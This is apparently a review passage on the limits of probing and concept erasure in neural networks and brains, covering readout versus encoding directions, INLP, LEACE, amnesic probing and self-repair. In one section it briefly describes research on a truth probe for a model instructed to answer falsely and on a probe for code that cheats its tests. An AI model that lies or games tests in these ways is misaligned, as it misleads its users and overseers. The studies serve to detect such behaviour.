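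Their clearest example is visual motion. Most cells in V5/MT+, a region that specialises in processing motion, respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half do in the primary visual cortex (V1). Yet in one imaging study a classifier decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+. The difference may come from a response bias in the early visual areas, which the scanner picks up but which has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. The result also counts against the suggestion that the dictum holds at least for the regions where decoding works best.

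Failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that the information is absent. Recordings from single neurons show that certain areas of the macaque brain strongly represent face identity, but classifiers could not decode identity from scans of the same areas.

Ritchie and colleagues use examples from research papers and reviews to answer another defence of the dictum, which is that no serious scientist believes it. One example defines information as explicitly represented if it can be read out with a linear combination of neural activity.

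A better defence relies on behaviour. In a study by Williams and colleagues, people judged the shapes of objects while in a scanner. The researchers could decode shape from early visual areas whether the answers were right or wrong, but they could decode it from a later area, the lateral occipital complex, only when the answers were right. This suggests that behaviour depends on the later area. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but not as proof, because activity in one region can correlate with information that the brain uses in another. They recommend testing whether the structure of the activity predicts behaviour in detail. For example, people respond faster to images whose activity patterns lie further from the classifier's boundary. This test is more demanding but still correlational, and they don't claim that such results are sufficient proof.

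de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the problem to a confusion about who receives the information. A decoding experiment shows what a scientist can learn from brain activity, whereas neuroscience wants to know what the rest of the brain can learn from it. Their example is a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. In one design the heater runs for as long as current flows, and in another each pulse of current switches it on or off. Measuring the current does not reveal what it tells the heater to do without knowing how the heater responds.

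They conclude that a V1 neuron's firing isn't information if it never affects any area that V1 sends signals to, even if it correlates with behaviour. This is partly a dispute about the word "information". Mutual information is well defined whether or not anything receives the signal, and "encoded but not used" describes the same neuron without denying that it carries information. Whichever wording is used, measuring the signal alone cannot show whether it has an effect.

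The objections apply less strongly to artificial networks in one respect. A brain scanner measures changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of tissue, and a typical block in V1 contains around 40,000 neurons. No neuron receives the signal that the classifier reads. A probe on an artificial network can read exactly the numbers that the next layer receives, so the signal does exist inside the network. It is still uncertain whether anything in the network responds to it. Researchers can test this more directly than in a brain scan, because they can erase or replace part of an activation and run the network again on the same input.

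## Why the direction a probe reads need not be the direction the network acts on

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to decide how to change the activation. An obvious choice is to move it along the readout direction, the weight vector w of a linear probe. But those weights only show how to predict the property from the activation. They don't show how the activation changes with the property, or which changes affect the later layers. Two other directions describe those things:

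- The encoding direction a is the direction in which activations move when the property changes. Researchers usually estimate it by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other.
- The response direction g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activation, the direction in which a small step raises the output fastest. In most networks it varies from input to input.

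For small changes, the network uses the property if g·a is not zero, because moving the activation along a then changes the output. The readout direction doesn't appear in this condition.

### A two-coordinate example

Suppose z is the property the probe reads and n is something unrelated. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the activation is h = (z + n, n). A probe with the weights (1, −1) computes (z + n) − n = z, so it is always right. The second coordinate alone contains no information about z, but the probe gives it as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels n. Without the second coordinate, a probe would be right only 75 per cent of the time, since the first coordinate is 0 whenever z and n differ.

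When z changes from −1 to +1 and n stays the same, the activation moves by (2, 0), so the encoding direction is (1, 0). Moving the activation by (2, 0) raises the probe's reading by 2, and so does moving it by (1, −1), along the readout direction. The two moves can have very different effects on the output:

| Output of the network | Response direction | Change in output after moving by (2, 0) | Change in output after moving by (1, −1) |
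|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂, which equals z | (1, −1) | +2 | +2 |
| h₂, which equals n | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| h₁ + h₂, which equals z + 2n | (1, 1) | +2 | 0 |

The network that outputs h₂ doesn't use z, but its output changes when the activation moves along the readout direction. A researcher who made only that move would wrongly conclude that the network uses z. The network that outputs h₁ + h₂ does use z, but the same move leaves its output unchanged, so the researcher wouldn't detect that use.

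The readout direction is the wrong direction for changing z alone, because moving along it also changes the second coordinate, which encodes n. If z = −1 and n = 1, the activation is (0, 1). Adding (2, 0) gives (2, 1), the activation for z = 1 and n = 1. Adding (1, −1), a step along the readout direction, gives (1, 0), which no combination of z and n produces.

### Converting weights into patterns

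Brain researchers had the same problem when they interpreted the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of one channel that records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives weight to a channel that contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

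They derived a formula that converts weights into an encoding direction, which they call an activation pattern. For a probe with a single output it is

a ∝ Σw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair varies together. In the two-coordinate example, the rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), as expected.

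Solving the formula for the weights gives w ∝ Σ⁻¹a. The inverse covariance reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. The readout and encoding directions are guaranteed to coincide only if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated, and there is no reason to expect the coordinates of a network's activations to be uncorrelated either.

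A linear classifier can even give an uninformative coordinate more weight than an informative one. In another of the paper's examples, two conditions differ on average only in the first channel, but the best linear classifier has weights (1, 2). Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated recordings from 64 channels, in which a strong distracting signal partly overlapped with the signal of interest. The correlation between the classifier's weights and the true pattern was between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on how they constrained the weights during training. Converting the weights into a pattern raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. Forcing most of the weights to zero didn't solve the problem, because a classifier may need only a few channels to extract a signal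 that is present in many.

A large probe weight is therefore weak evidence that a coordinate encodes the property, and a small weight is weak evidence that it doesn't. Even the sign can be misleading. The conversion corrects for this, but it doesn't separate the property from its correlates. If z and n had the same value three times out of four, the weights (1, −1) would still predict z perfectly, but the difference between the class means would be (3, 1) instead of (2, 0), because n would tend to change with z. The conversion also uses only the activations, so it can't show what later layers respond to.

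### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch tried to connect measuring a concept with changing it. They started from the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation h and that token's vector γ. The dot product of h and γ(queen) − γ(king) is therefore the log odds of "queen" against "king". Averaging these vector differences over many word pairs that differ in gender gives a direction for measuring gender.

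To change the concept, a researcher needs a vector that shifts these odds when added to h but leaves unrelated concepts alone, such as whether the next word is English or French. Adding the measuring direction itself may change both. Park and colleagues therefore defined a causal inner product, a way of multiplying two vectors in which the measuring directions of concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. They estimated it as

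⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. Multiplying a measuring direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ then gives the direction for changing the concept.

Suppose a network measures z with (1, −1) and n with (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so adding (1, −1) to the activation raises the measurement of z but lowers that of n. If the matrix in the causal inner product has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the two vectors are perpendicular under that inner product. Multiplying (1, −1) by the matrix gives (1, 0), and adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the measurement of z without changing that of n. In this example, the matrix is also the covariance matrix of the activations, but the two matrices come from different data and may differ in a trained model.

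The method has the advantage of taking its measuring direction from the model's output weights, so the last layer responds to that direction. But it assumes that unrelated concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary, and it doesn't directly apply to middle layers, where nonlinear components also read the activation. A 2025 follow-up on hierarchies of concepts has similar limits. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that it covers only the output vectors, and only concepts that a single token can express.

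### Neurons that predict and neurons that matter

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested whether the coordinates that help a probe most are also the ones that affect a model's output. They called each of the 768 coordinates of a word's activation in multilingual BERT a neuron, and ranked the neurons in three ways for properties such as tense, gender and number. The first method ranked neurons by the size of a linear probe's weights. The second repeatedly added the neuron that most improved the predictions of a Gaussian probe, which assumes that the activations in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. The third used no probe and ranked neurons by the difference between their class means.

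They then shifted the top-ranked neurons towards the average for a different value of the property, and counted how often the model's predicted word changed in that property alone. Changing tense, for example, should turn "makes" into "made", not "prepared". The Gaussian ranking had predicted the property best when few neurons were used. But in the last layer, its neurons produced the intended change in grammatical number in Spanish 16 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the linear probe's neurons and 40 per cent for those ranked by class means. For English tense, the figures were 41, 51 and 46 per cent, in the same order. The class-mean ranking needed 30 neurons to reach its figure, the linear ranking 60 and the Gaussian ranking 120.

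The comparison favours the class-mean ranking because the researchers shifted each neuron in proportion to the same difference in means they used to rank it. When they set neurons to zero instead, the three rankings gave similar results, and zeroing several hundred neurons often had no effect. Comparing the two probes is more informative because neither probe's ranking is built from class means, although the linear probe's ranking usually overlaps more with the class-mean ranking. At least in this model, the neurons most useful for prediction were not the most effective ones to change.

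### Directions for a hierarchy

Class means did much worse when Sakata and colleagues looked for directions that encode membership of a category, such as Paris being part of France. They compared three methods: averaging the activations of all the members of a category, using the weights of a linear classifier, and using the model's derivatives. The third method found how the activation for "Paris" affects a later activation for "France", then worked backwards from "France" to a direction in the earlier layer.

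To test decoding, they checked whether the correct category's direction had the largest dot product with the activation. To test whether a direction affected the model, they subtracted the France direction from the activation for "Paris", added the Germany direction, and checked whether the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, averaged over five subject areas.

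| Source of the direction | Correct category decoded | Prediction successfully changed |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Classifier weights | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| The model's derivatives | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Encoding directions estimated from class means are therefore not always better for interventions than readout directions. Unlike the other two, the successful method accounts for how later layers respond. Random changes of the same size had a success rate of 0.0014.

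Using the derivatives, Sakata and colleagues could decode the categories in all four models they tested, but the effect of interventions on predictions varied widely. In Qwen3 14B, decoding accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across subject areas, while the success rate of interventions ranged from 0.12 to 0.55. For a hierarchy of research topics, interventions had a success rate of no more than 0.19 in any model. Directions learned in one subject area could often decode categories in another, but they were much less effective at changing predictions there.

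These low rates show that a direction can be good for decoding a category without giving much control over the model's answer. They don't prove that Qwen3 14B makes little use of the hierarchy, because the researchers added the same vectors at every layer, and a direction that matters in one layer may have no effect, or an unwanted one, in another.

### A truth probe in Gemma

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare, at the level of smaller components, a probe with the model it was reading. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned list. Each vector is called a feature, and its weight measures how active the feature is.

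Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements "True" or "False". The probe distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each feature's vector aligned with the probe direction, and again by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changed with the feature's activity. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.02 expected by chance, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not the ones to which the answer was most sensitive.

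They then removed features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. Features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers when they removed 16 of them, and 27 per cent when they removed 54. To find that many shared features, they had to go further down both lists. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and random features 1 per cent. A separate comparison, averaged over five runs, removed 16 features at a time:

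| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Steepest effect on the answer | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features whose removal flipped the most answers were those that contributed most to the probe's reading, after accounting for how active each feature was. A feature can be closely aligned with the probe but rarely active, in which case removing it changes little. The formula of Haufe and colleagues makes a similar correction by combining a probe's weights with how the activations vary. Removing the features with the largest gradients also flipped few answers. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and a feature that would strongly affect the answer if it were active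 may rarely be active.

Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the study doesn't show that the probe's direction was irrelevant. It also isn't a clean test of readout directions, because the researchers obtained their probe by predicting activations from the truth labels, which makes it closer to an encoding direction. They avoided logistic regression because its weights were unstable. Its accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or more however strongly they penalised large weights, but at the strongest penalty, only about four of the 30 features with the largest weights were the same as with no penalty. Two probes can evidently be almost equally accurate while relying on very different features.

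Almost all the flips caused by removing the shared features were from "True" to "False", and the model's factual accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The removal therefore biased the model towards answering "False" instead of making it honest. The results come from one model, one layer and one task. When the researchers tried the method on a probe for code that cheats its tests, the autoencoder preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's signal, so they couldn't make the same comparison.

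### Reading and sensitivity during training

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how the overlap between readout and response directions changes as a model learns. They trained linear probes for 12 properties on 19 saved versions of two Pythia language models, from the first training step to the last. For each version, they also computed the gradient of the next-token prediction error and the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lay in the directions the probe used. They compared this fraction with the fraction expected for random directions, and subtracted the result for a control task with random labels.

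After the first 32 steps, the overlap in the larger model exceeded that for the control task in about 90 per cent of measurements, so readout and response directions are usually related. But the overlap did not consistently rise and fall with the probe's success. For part of speech, the overlap peaked early in training and then declined, while the property remained easy to decode. The overlap first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for nine of the 12 properties in the larger model and 11 in the smaller one.

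This measure has the same weakness as any other that relies on probe weights. In the two-coordinate example, the response direction of the network that outputs h₁ + h₂ is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the readout direction (1, −1). The measured overlap would be zero, even though the output depends on z. A decline in the overlap therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped using a property.

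### What makes a neuron fire and what it contributes

The perceptrons in a transformer separate reading from acting. Each hidden unit, or neuron, has one set of weights that determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream. It then multiplies its activation by a different, fixed vector and adds the result to the stream.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that researchers have found neurons confusing partly because they looked mainly at what makes neurons fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for text about a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes the name "John", from John the Ripper and the apostle John, which connects the seemingly unrelated topics. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap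 found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Depending on its labels, a probe trained on this neuron's activation might detect religious or computing texts without revealing that the neuron promotes a name. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers chose neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

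A probe can also give large weights to weak neuron activations, so it may find information in activity that has very little effect on the model's predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time they ran a Qwen model, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent.

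## Taking information out: erasure experiments

A direct way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property from an activation, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs. An unchanged output is taken to mean that the network did not use the property there, and a drop in performance that it did. But the output may also stay the same because later layers can still recover the property from what is left, and performance may fall because the removal destroyed other information too.

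### Nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, mainly as a way to keep classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender. For a property with two values it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations, which gives a readout direction w.
2. Replace each activation h with h − (w·h / w·w)w. This sets its component along w to zero, so the probe now gives every input the same score.
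3. Train a new probe on the altered activations. It usually still beats guessing, because other directions also carry some of the information.
4. Remove the new probe's direction too, and repeat until no new linear probe does better than always choosing the most common value.

When a property has more than two values, each round removes about as many directions as there are values.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors, using words with strong male or female associations. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent.

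Erasure can go wrong on the activations (z + n, n) from the previous section, where z and n are independent and each is +1 or −1. The probe's direction is (1, −1), and projecting it out leaves (n + z/2, n + z/2). A new linear probe can still predict z correctly 75 per cent of the time, and a nonlinear one is always right, because the four combinations of z and n give four different numbers. A second round of INLP removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0) for every input, which erases n along with z.

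### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to erase linearly readable information about a property in one step. They proved that linear probes can learn nothing about a property exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe then gives every class the same average score. Training a probe usually means minimising a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, and the average of such a loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the class's average score. The probe can therefore do no better than a constant guess.

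Many changes to the activations would make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that is correlated with the property, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. If the property has two values and the covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

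r(h) = h − a · w·(h − μ) / (w·a),

where a is the difference between the class means and w = Σ⁻¹a. LEACE therefore measures the property along the readout direction but subtracts it along the encoding direction.

In the example, w is (1, −1), a is proportional to (1, 0) and μ is zero. LEACE subtracts (z, 0), which removes all information about z and leaves (n, n), so n is fully preserved. The table shows how the two methods affect the three small networks from the previous section.

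| Output of the network | Before erasure | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂ | z | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | n | n + z/2 | n |
| h₁ + h₂ | z + 2n | z + 2n | 2n |

One round of INLP, like moving the activation along the readout direction, leads to the wrong conclusion about the second and third networks. LEACE leads to the right conclusion about all three.

### Amnesic probing

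In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so the task was close to copying, and BERT's accuracy before any erasure was about 94 per cent.

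The experiment had two controls. Any change to an activation may do damage, so the first control removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second gave the correct value of the property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the property was enough to explain the damage.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
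|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Erasing coarse part of speech, which distinguishes 12 classes such as noun and verb, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12 to 61.92 per cent, far more than the random control did. Restoring the labels raised it to 97.26 per cent. By contrast, erasing information about where phrases start slightly improved word prediction, even though a probe could find those starts with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

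The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence. INLP removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random was enough to cut accuracy to 12.31 per cent. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.78 per cent, so the erasure had destroyed other useful information too.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (p = 0.871). But they compared only six properties, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. They also removed anywhere from 22 to 738 directions depending on the property, which makes the properties' importance hard to compare. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that decodable information can go unused, though only at the last layer,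 since BERT may have used the boundaries earlier.

The most convincing results come from a version of the experiment in which BERT predicted hidden words from their context. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 56.98 to 33.28 per cent, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 54.55. The damage was concentrated in grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3. The errors were also those to expect from a model without part of speech information. In sentences that called for "and" and "of", the altered model predicted "rotate" and "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982.

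### The same experiment with smaller erasures

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They compared INLP with LEACE and with mean projection. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other activations to the average of that class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), co-written by two of the three researchers, proposed the method and reported that one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the word vectors less.

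The table gives BERT's accuracy when it could see the word. It was 94.12 per cent before erasure.

| What the researchers removed | Dependency labels (%) | Fine-grained part of speech (%) | Coarse part of speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, with INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| The property, with mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
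| The property, with LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

For dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech, random removal did more damage than INLP, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses either. The original experiment showed a clear effect for fine-grained part of speech. The results probably differ because of chance in how INLP's classifiers train, since INLP needed 765 projections this time instead of 585.

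Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and removing the same number at random had almost no effect. With these methods, all three properties mattered to word prediction, but much less than the original figures suggested. The drop in accuracy from removing dependency labels shrank from 87 percentage points to 7 with LEACE, and fine-grained part of speech replaced them as the most important of the three. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy above 96 per cent in every case. The results come from a single run on one model, but that can't explain such large gaps between the methods.

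Belrose and colleagues found that the erasure method can also change the layer at which a property seems to matter most. They erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only mild effects up to layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Erasing grammatical number

When erasure has no effect, it is often unclear whether the network doesn't use the property or the researcher erased the wrong thing. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) reduced this ambiguity by choosing a task that requires the property. In "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", BERT can't reliably prefer "goes" to "go" without using the fact that "boy" is singular. Since BERT does well on such sentences, it must use grammatical number somewhere.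 The researchers could then investigate which encoding it uses, and where.

"Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number" trained separate sets of INLP probes on nouns and on masked verbs. Erasing number from either word with its own probes hurt BERT's performance on number agreement, but erasing it with the other word's probes had little effect. This is a stricter control than removing random directions, because both sets of probes find real number information and only one matches what BERT uses in that position. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could decode number from both, but erasing what it found affected the noun and barely the verb.

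Erasing grammatical number from the noun hurt performance only in the first eight layers, and erasing it from the hidden verb hurt performance only in the last few. BERT apparently passes the information from the noun to the verb in the layers between, largely through other words. When Lasri and colleagues blocked the verb's direct attention to the noun, accuracy fell by at most about 10 percentage points, but it fell by up to about 40 when they blocked every word's attention to the noun.

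Linear probes could read a noun's number almost perfectly in all 12 of BERT's layers, but erasing it in the last four did not affect the verb BERT predicted. For this task, BERT seems to use the number information at the noun only in earlier layers.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

INLP and LEACE hide a property from linear probes, but a network's later layers are nonlinear and may still be able to recover it. Suppose a unit's value h is 0 when the property z is −1, and is 1 or −1 equally often when z is 1. The average of h is 0 for both classes, so LEACE changes nothing. A perceptron with two hidden units can still recover z by computing s(h) + s(−h), where s replaces negative numbers with zero. This sum is 1 when z = 1 and 0 when z = −1.

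Even a linear score can still carry information about the class after erasure. Suppose a score is always 0 for one class, and for the other is 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 the rest. Both classes average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 sorts 87.5 per cent of a balanced dataset correctly. The guarantee covers probes that minimise a convex loss, not every threshold. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about measures that judge a score by how well it ranks pairs of examples.

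Averages that are equal over a whole dataset can also differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender could be hidden in a collection of biographies as a whole but still recoverable within the nurses' biographies.

One response is to erase the property with nonlinear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, describes a method that moves each activation according to the gradient of a nonlinear classifier. But hiding a property from one nonlinear probe doesn't hide it from all of them. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide it from every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the activation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. Complete removal is impossible as long as each sentence keeps a distinct activation.

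An eraser only has to prevent the rest of the network from using the information. Linear erasure comes close to doing this at the last layer, where a linear map turns activations into word scores. In earlier layers, a lack of effect shows at most that the network doesn't need the linearly available part of the information.

### Removing correlates along with the property

Erasure can also remove too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a margin-maximising probe can rely on a feature correlated with the property even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. The margin is the distance between the boundary and the closest training examples. If the correlated feature separates those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin, even though accuracy is already 100 per cent. INLP then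 projects out a direction that combines the property with the correlated feature.

Kumar and colleagues tested the effects of removing a property on classifiers that had no reason to use it. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" and "nobody", so they trained it on data in which the presence of such words didn't vary. They then used INLP to remove information about negation words. This should have made no difference, but the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in INLP's training data. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

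Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words, and sentence length was irrelevant. A few rounds of INLP made a classifier that had ignored length start to depend on it. The same thing happens in the second row of the earlier table, where the output changes from n to n + z/2.

Removing random directions can't reveal whether erasure also destroyed features correlated with the property, because random directions don't target those features. Giving the property's labels back to the network is a more informative control. If erasure destroyed a correlated feature that the task depends on, the labels can make up for the loss only as far as they predict that feature. However, this control also retrains the output layer, which may learn to use the labels even if the original network ignored the property.

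LEACE avoids the damage in the worked example because z and n are independent there. If z and n had the same value three times out of four, LEACE would leave (n − z/2, n − z/2), and the output of the network that reads only n would change. Any method that makes the class averages equal has to alter n in this case, because n helps to predict z. The best remedy is to fit the eraser on data in which the property and its likely correlates vary independently. Even this is not always enough with INLP. Kumar and colleagues saw accuracy on the artificial dataset fall to chance after many rounds, even without a correlation.

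### Compensation by other parts of the network

Later parts of a network may offset the effect of a removal. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments that remove whole components rather than properties. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly made up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, although dropout would be the most obvious way for a network to learn to cope with missing parts.

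Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a network compensates when a single attention head's output is replaced. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found such repair in many later layers of several models. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30 per cent came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a component tends to shrink the stream, so the division makes everything else count for more.

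Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it isn't a reaction to damage at all. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. When they weakened those neurons' signal step by step, most of the later units they examined responded in a straight line:

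E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is a unit's contribution to the correct answer and λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero, and in 52 of them it was negative. These 52 work against the signal in the intact model as well. Removing the signal removes their opposition, which looks like repair. The researchers had selected units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

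Erasure effects are harder to interpret when later components compensate for earlier ones. Suppose one component adds 3x to the output, and a later one reads that contribution and subtracts 2x. Erasing x from the first component then changes the output by x, not 3x. This change correctly measures how much the output depends on that information overall, but it understates how much the first component contributes. To measure that contribution, researchers have to hold the later components fixed.

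Later layers may also recover the erased property. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers while the words were visible, probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer, fitting each eraser on activations that the previous erasers had already altered. In LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech this way raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the eraser.

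### Activations that no sentence produces

Erasure can also create activations that never occur in ordinary use. LEACE turns (2, 1) and (0, 1), the example's activations for n = 1, into (1, 1), which lies halfway between them and which no input produces. A linear output at this point is the average of the outputs for the two original activations, but a nonlinear layer's response may reveal little about how it processes real activations.

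Using LEACE to remove part of speech at every layer of the language model Pythia 12B raised the model's error from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte. A predictor that uses only how common each token is has an error of 2.66. A model that had lost only part of speech should do better than that, so some of the increase probably comes from general disruption to the model.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared erasure with methods that change a property to a different value. They altered BERT's activations for hidden verbs, targeting the grammatical number of the subject, and used separately trained probes to score each method on three measures:

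- **Completeness** is how close the probe's prediction comes to the intended one. After a change from singular to plural, it should be certain of "plural". After erasure, it should give both values equal probability.
- **Selectivity** is how little the change affects the prediction for another property, here the number of a different noun just before the verb.
- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

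The table gives each method's last-layer scores at the setting that made the method most reliable. INLP and RLACE are linear erasure methods. AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP, but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries. FGSM, AutoAttack and PGD follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
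| AlterRep | Changes the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Changes the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
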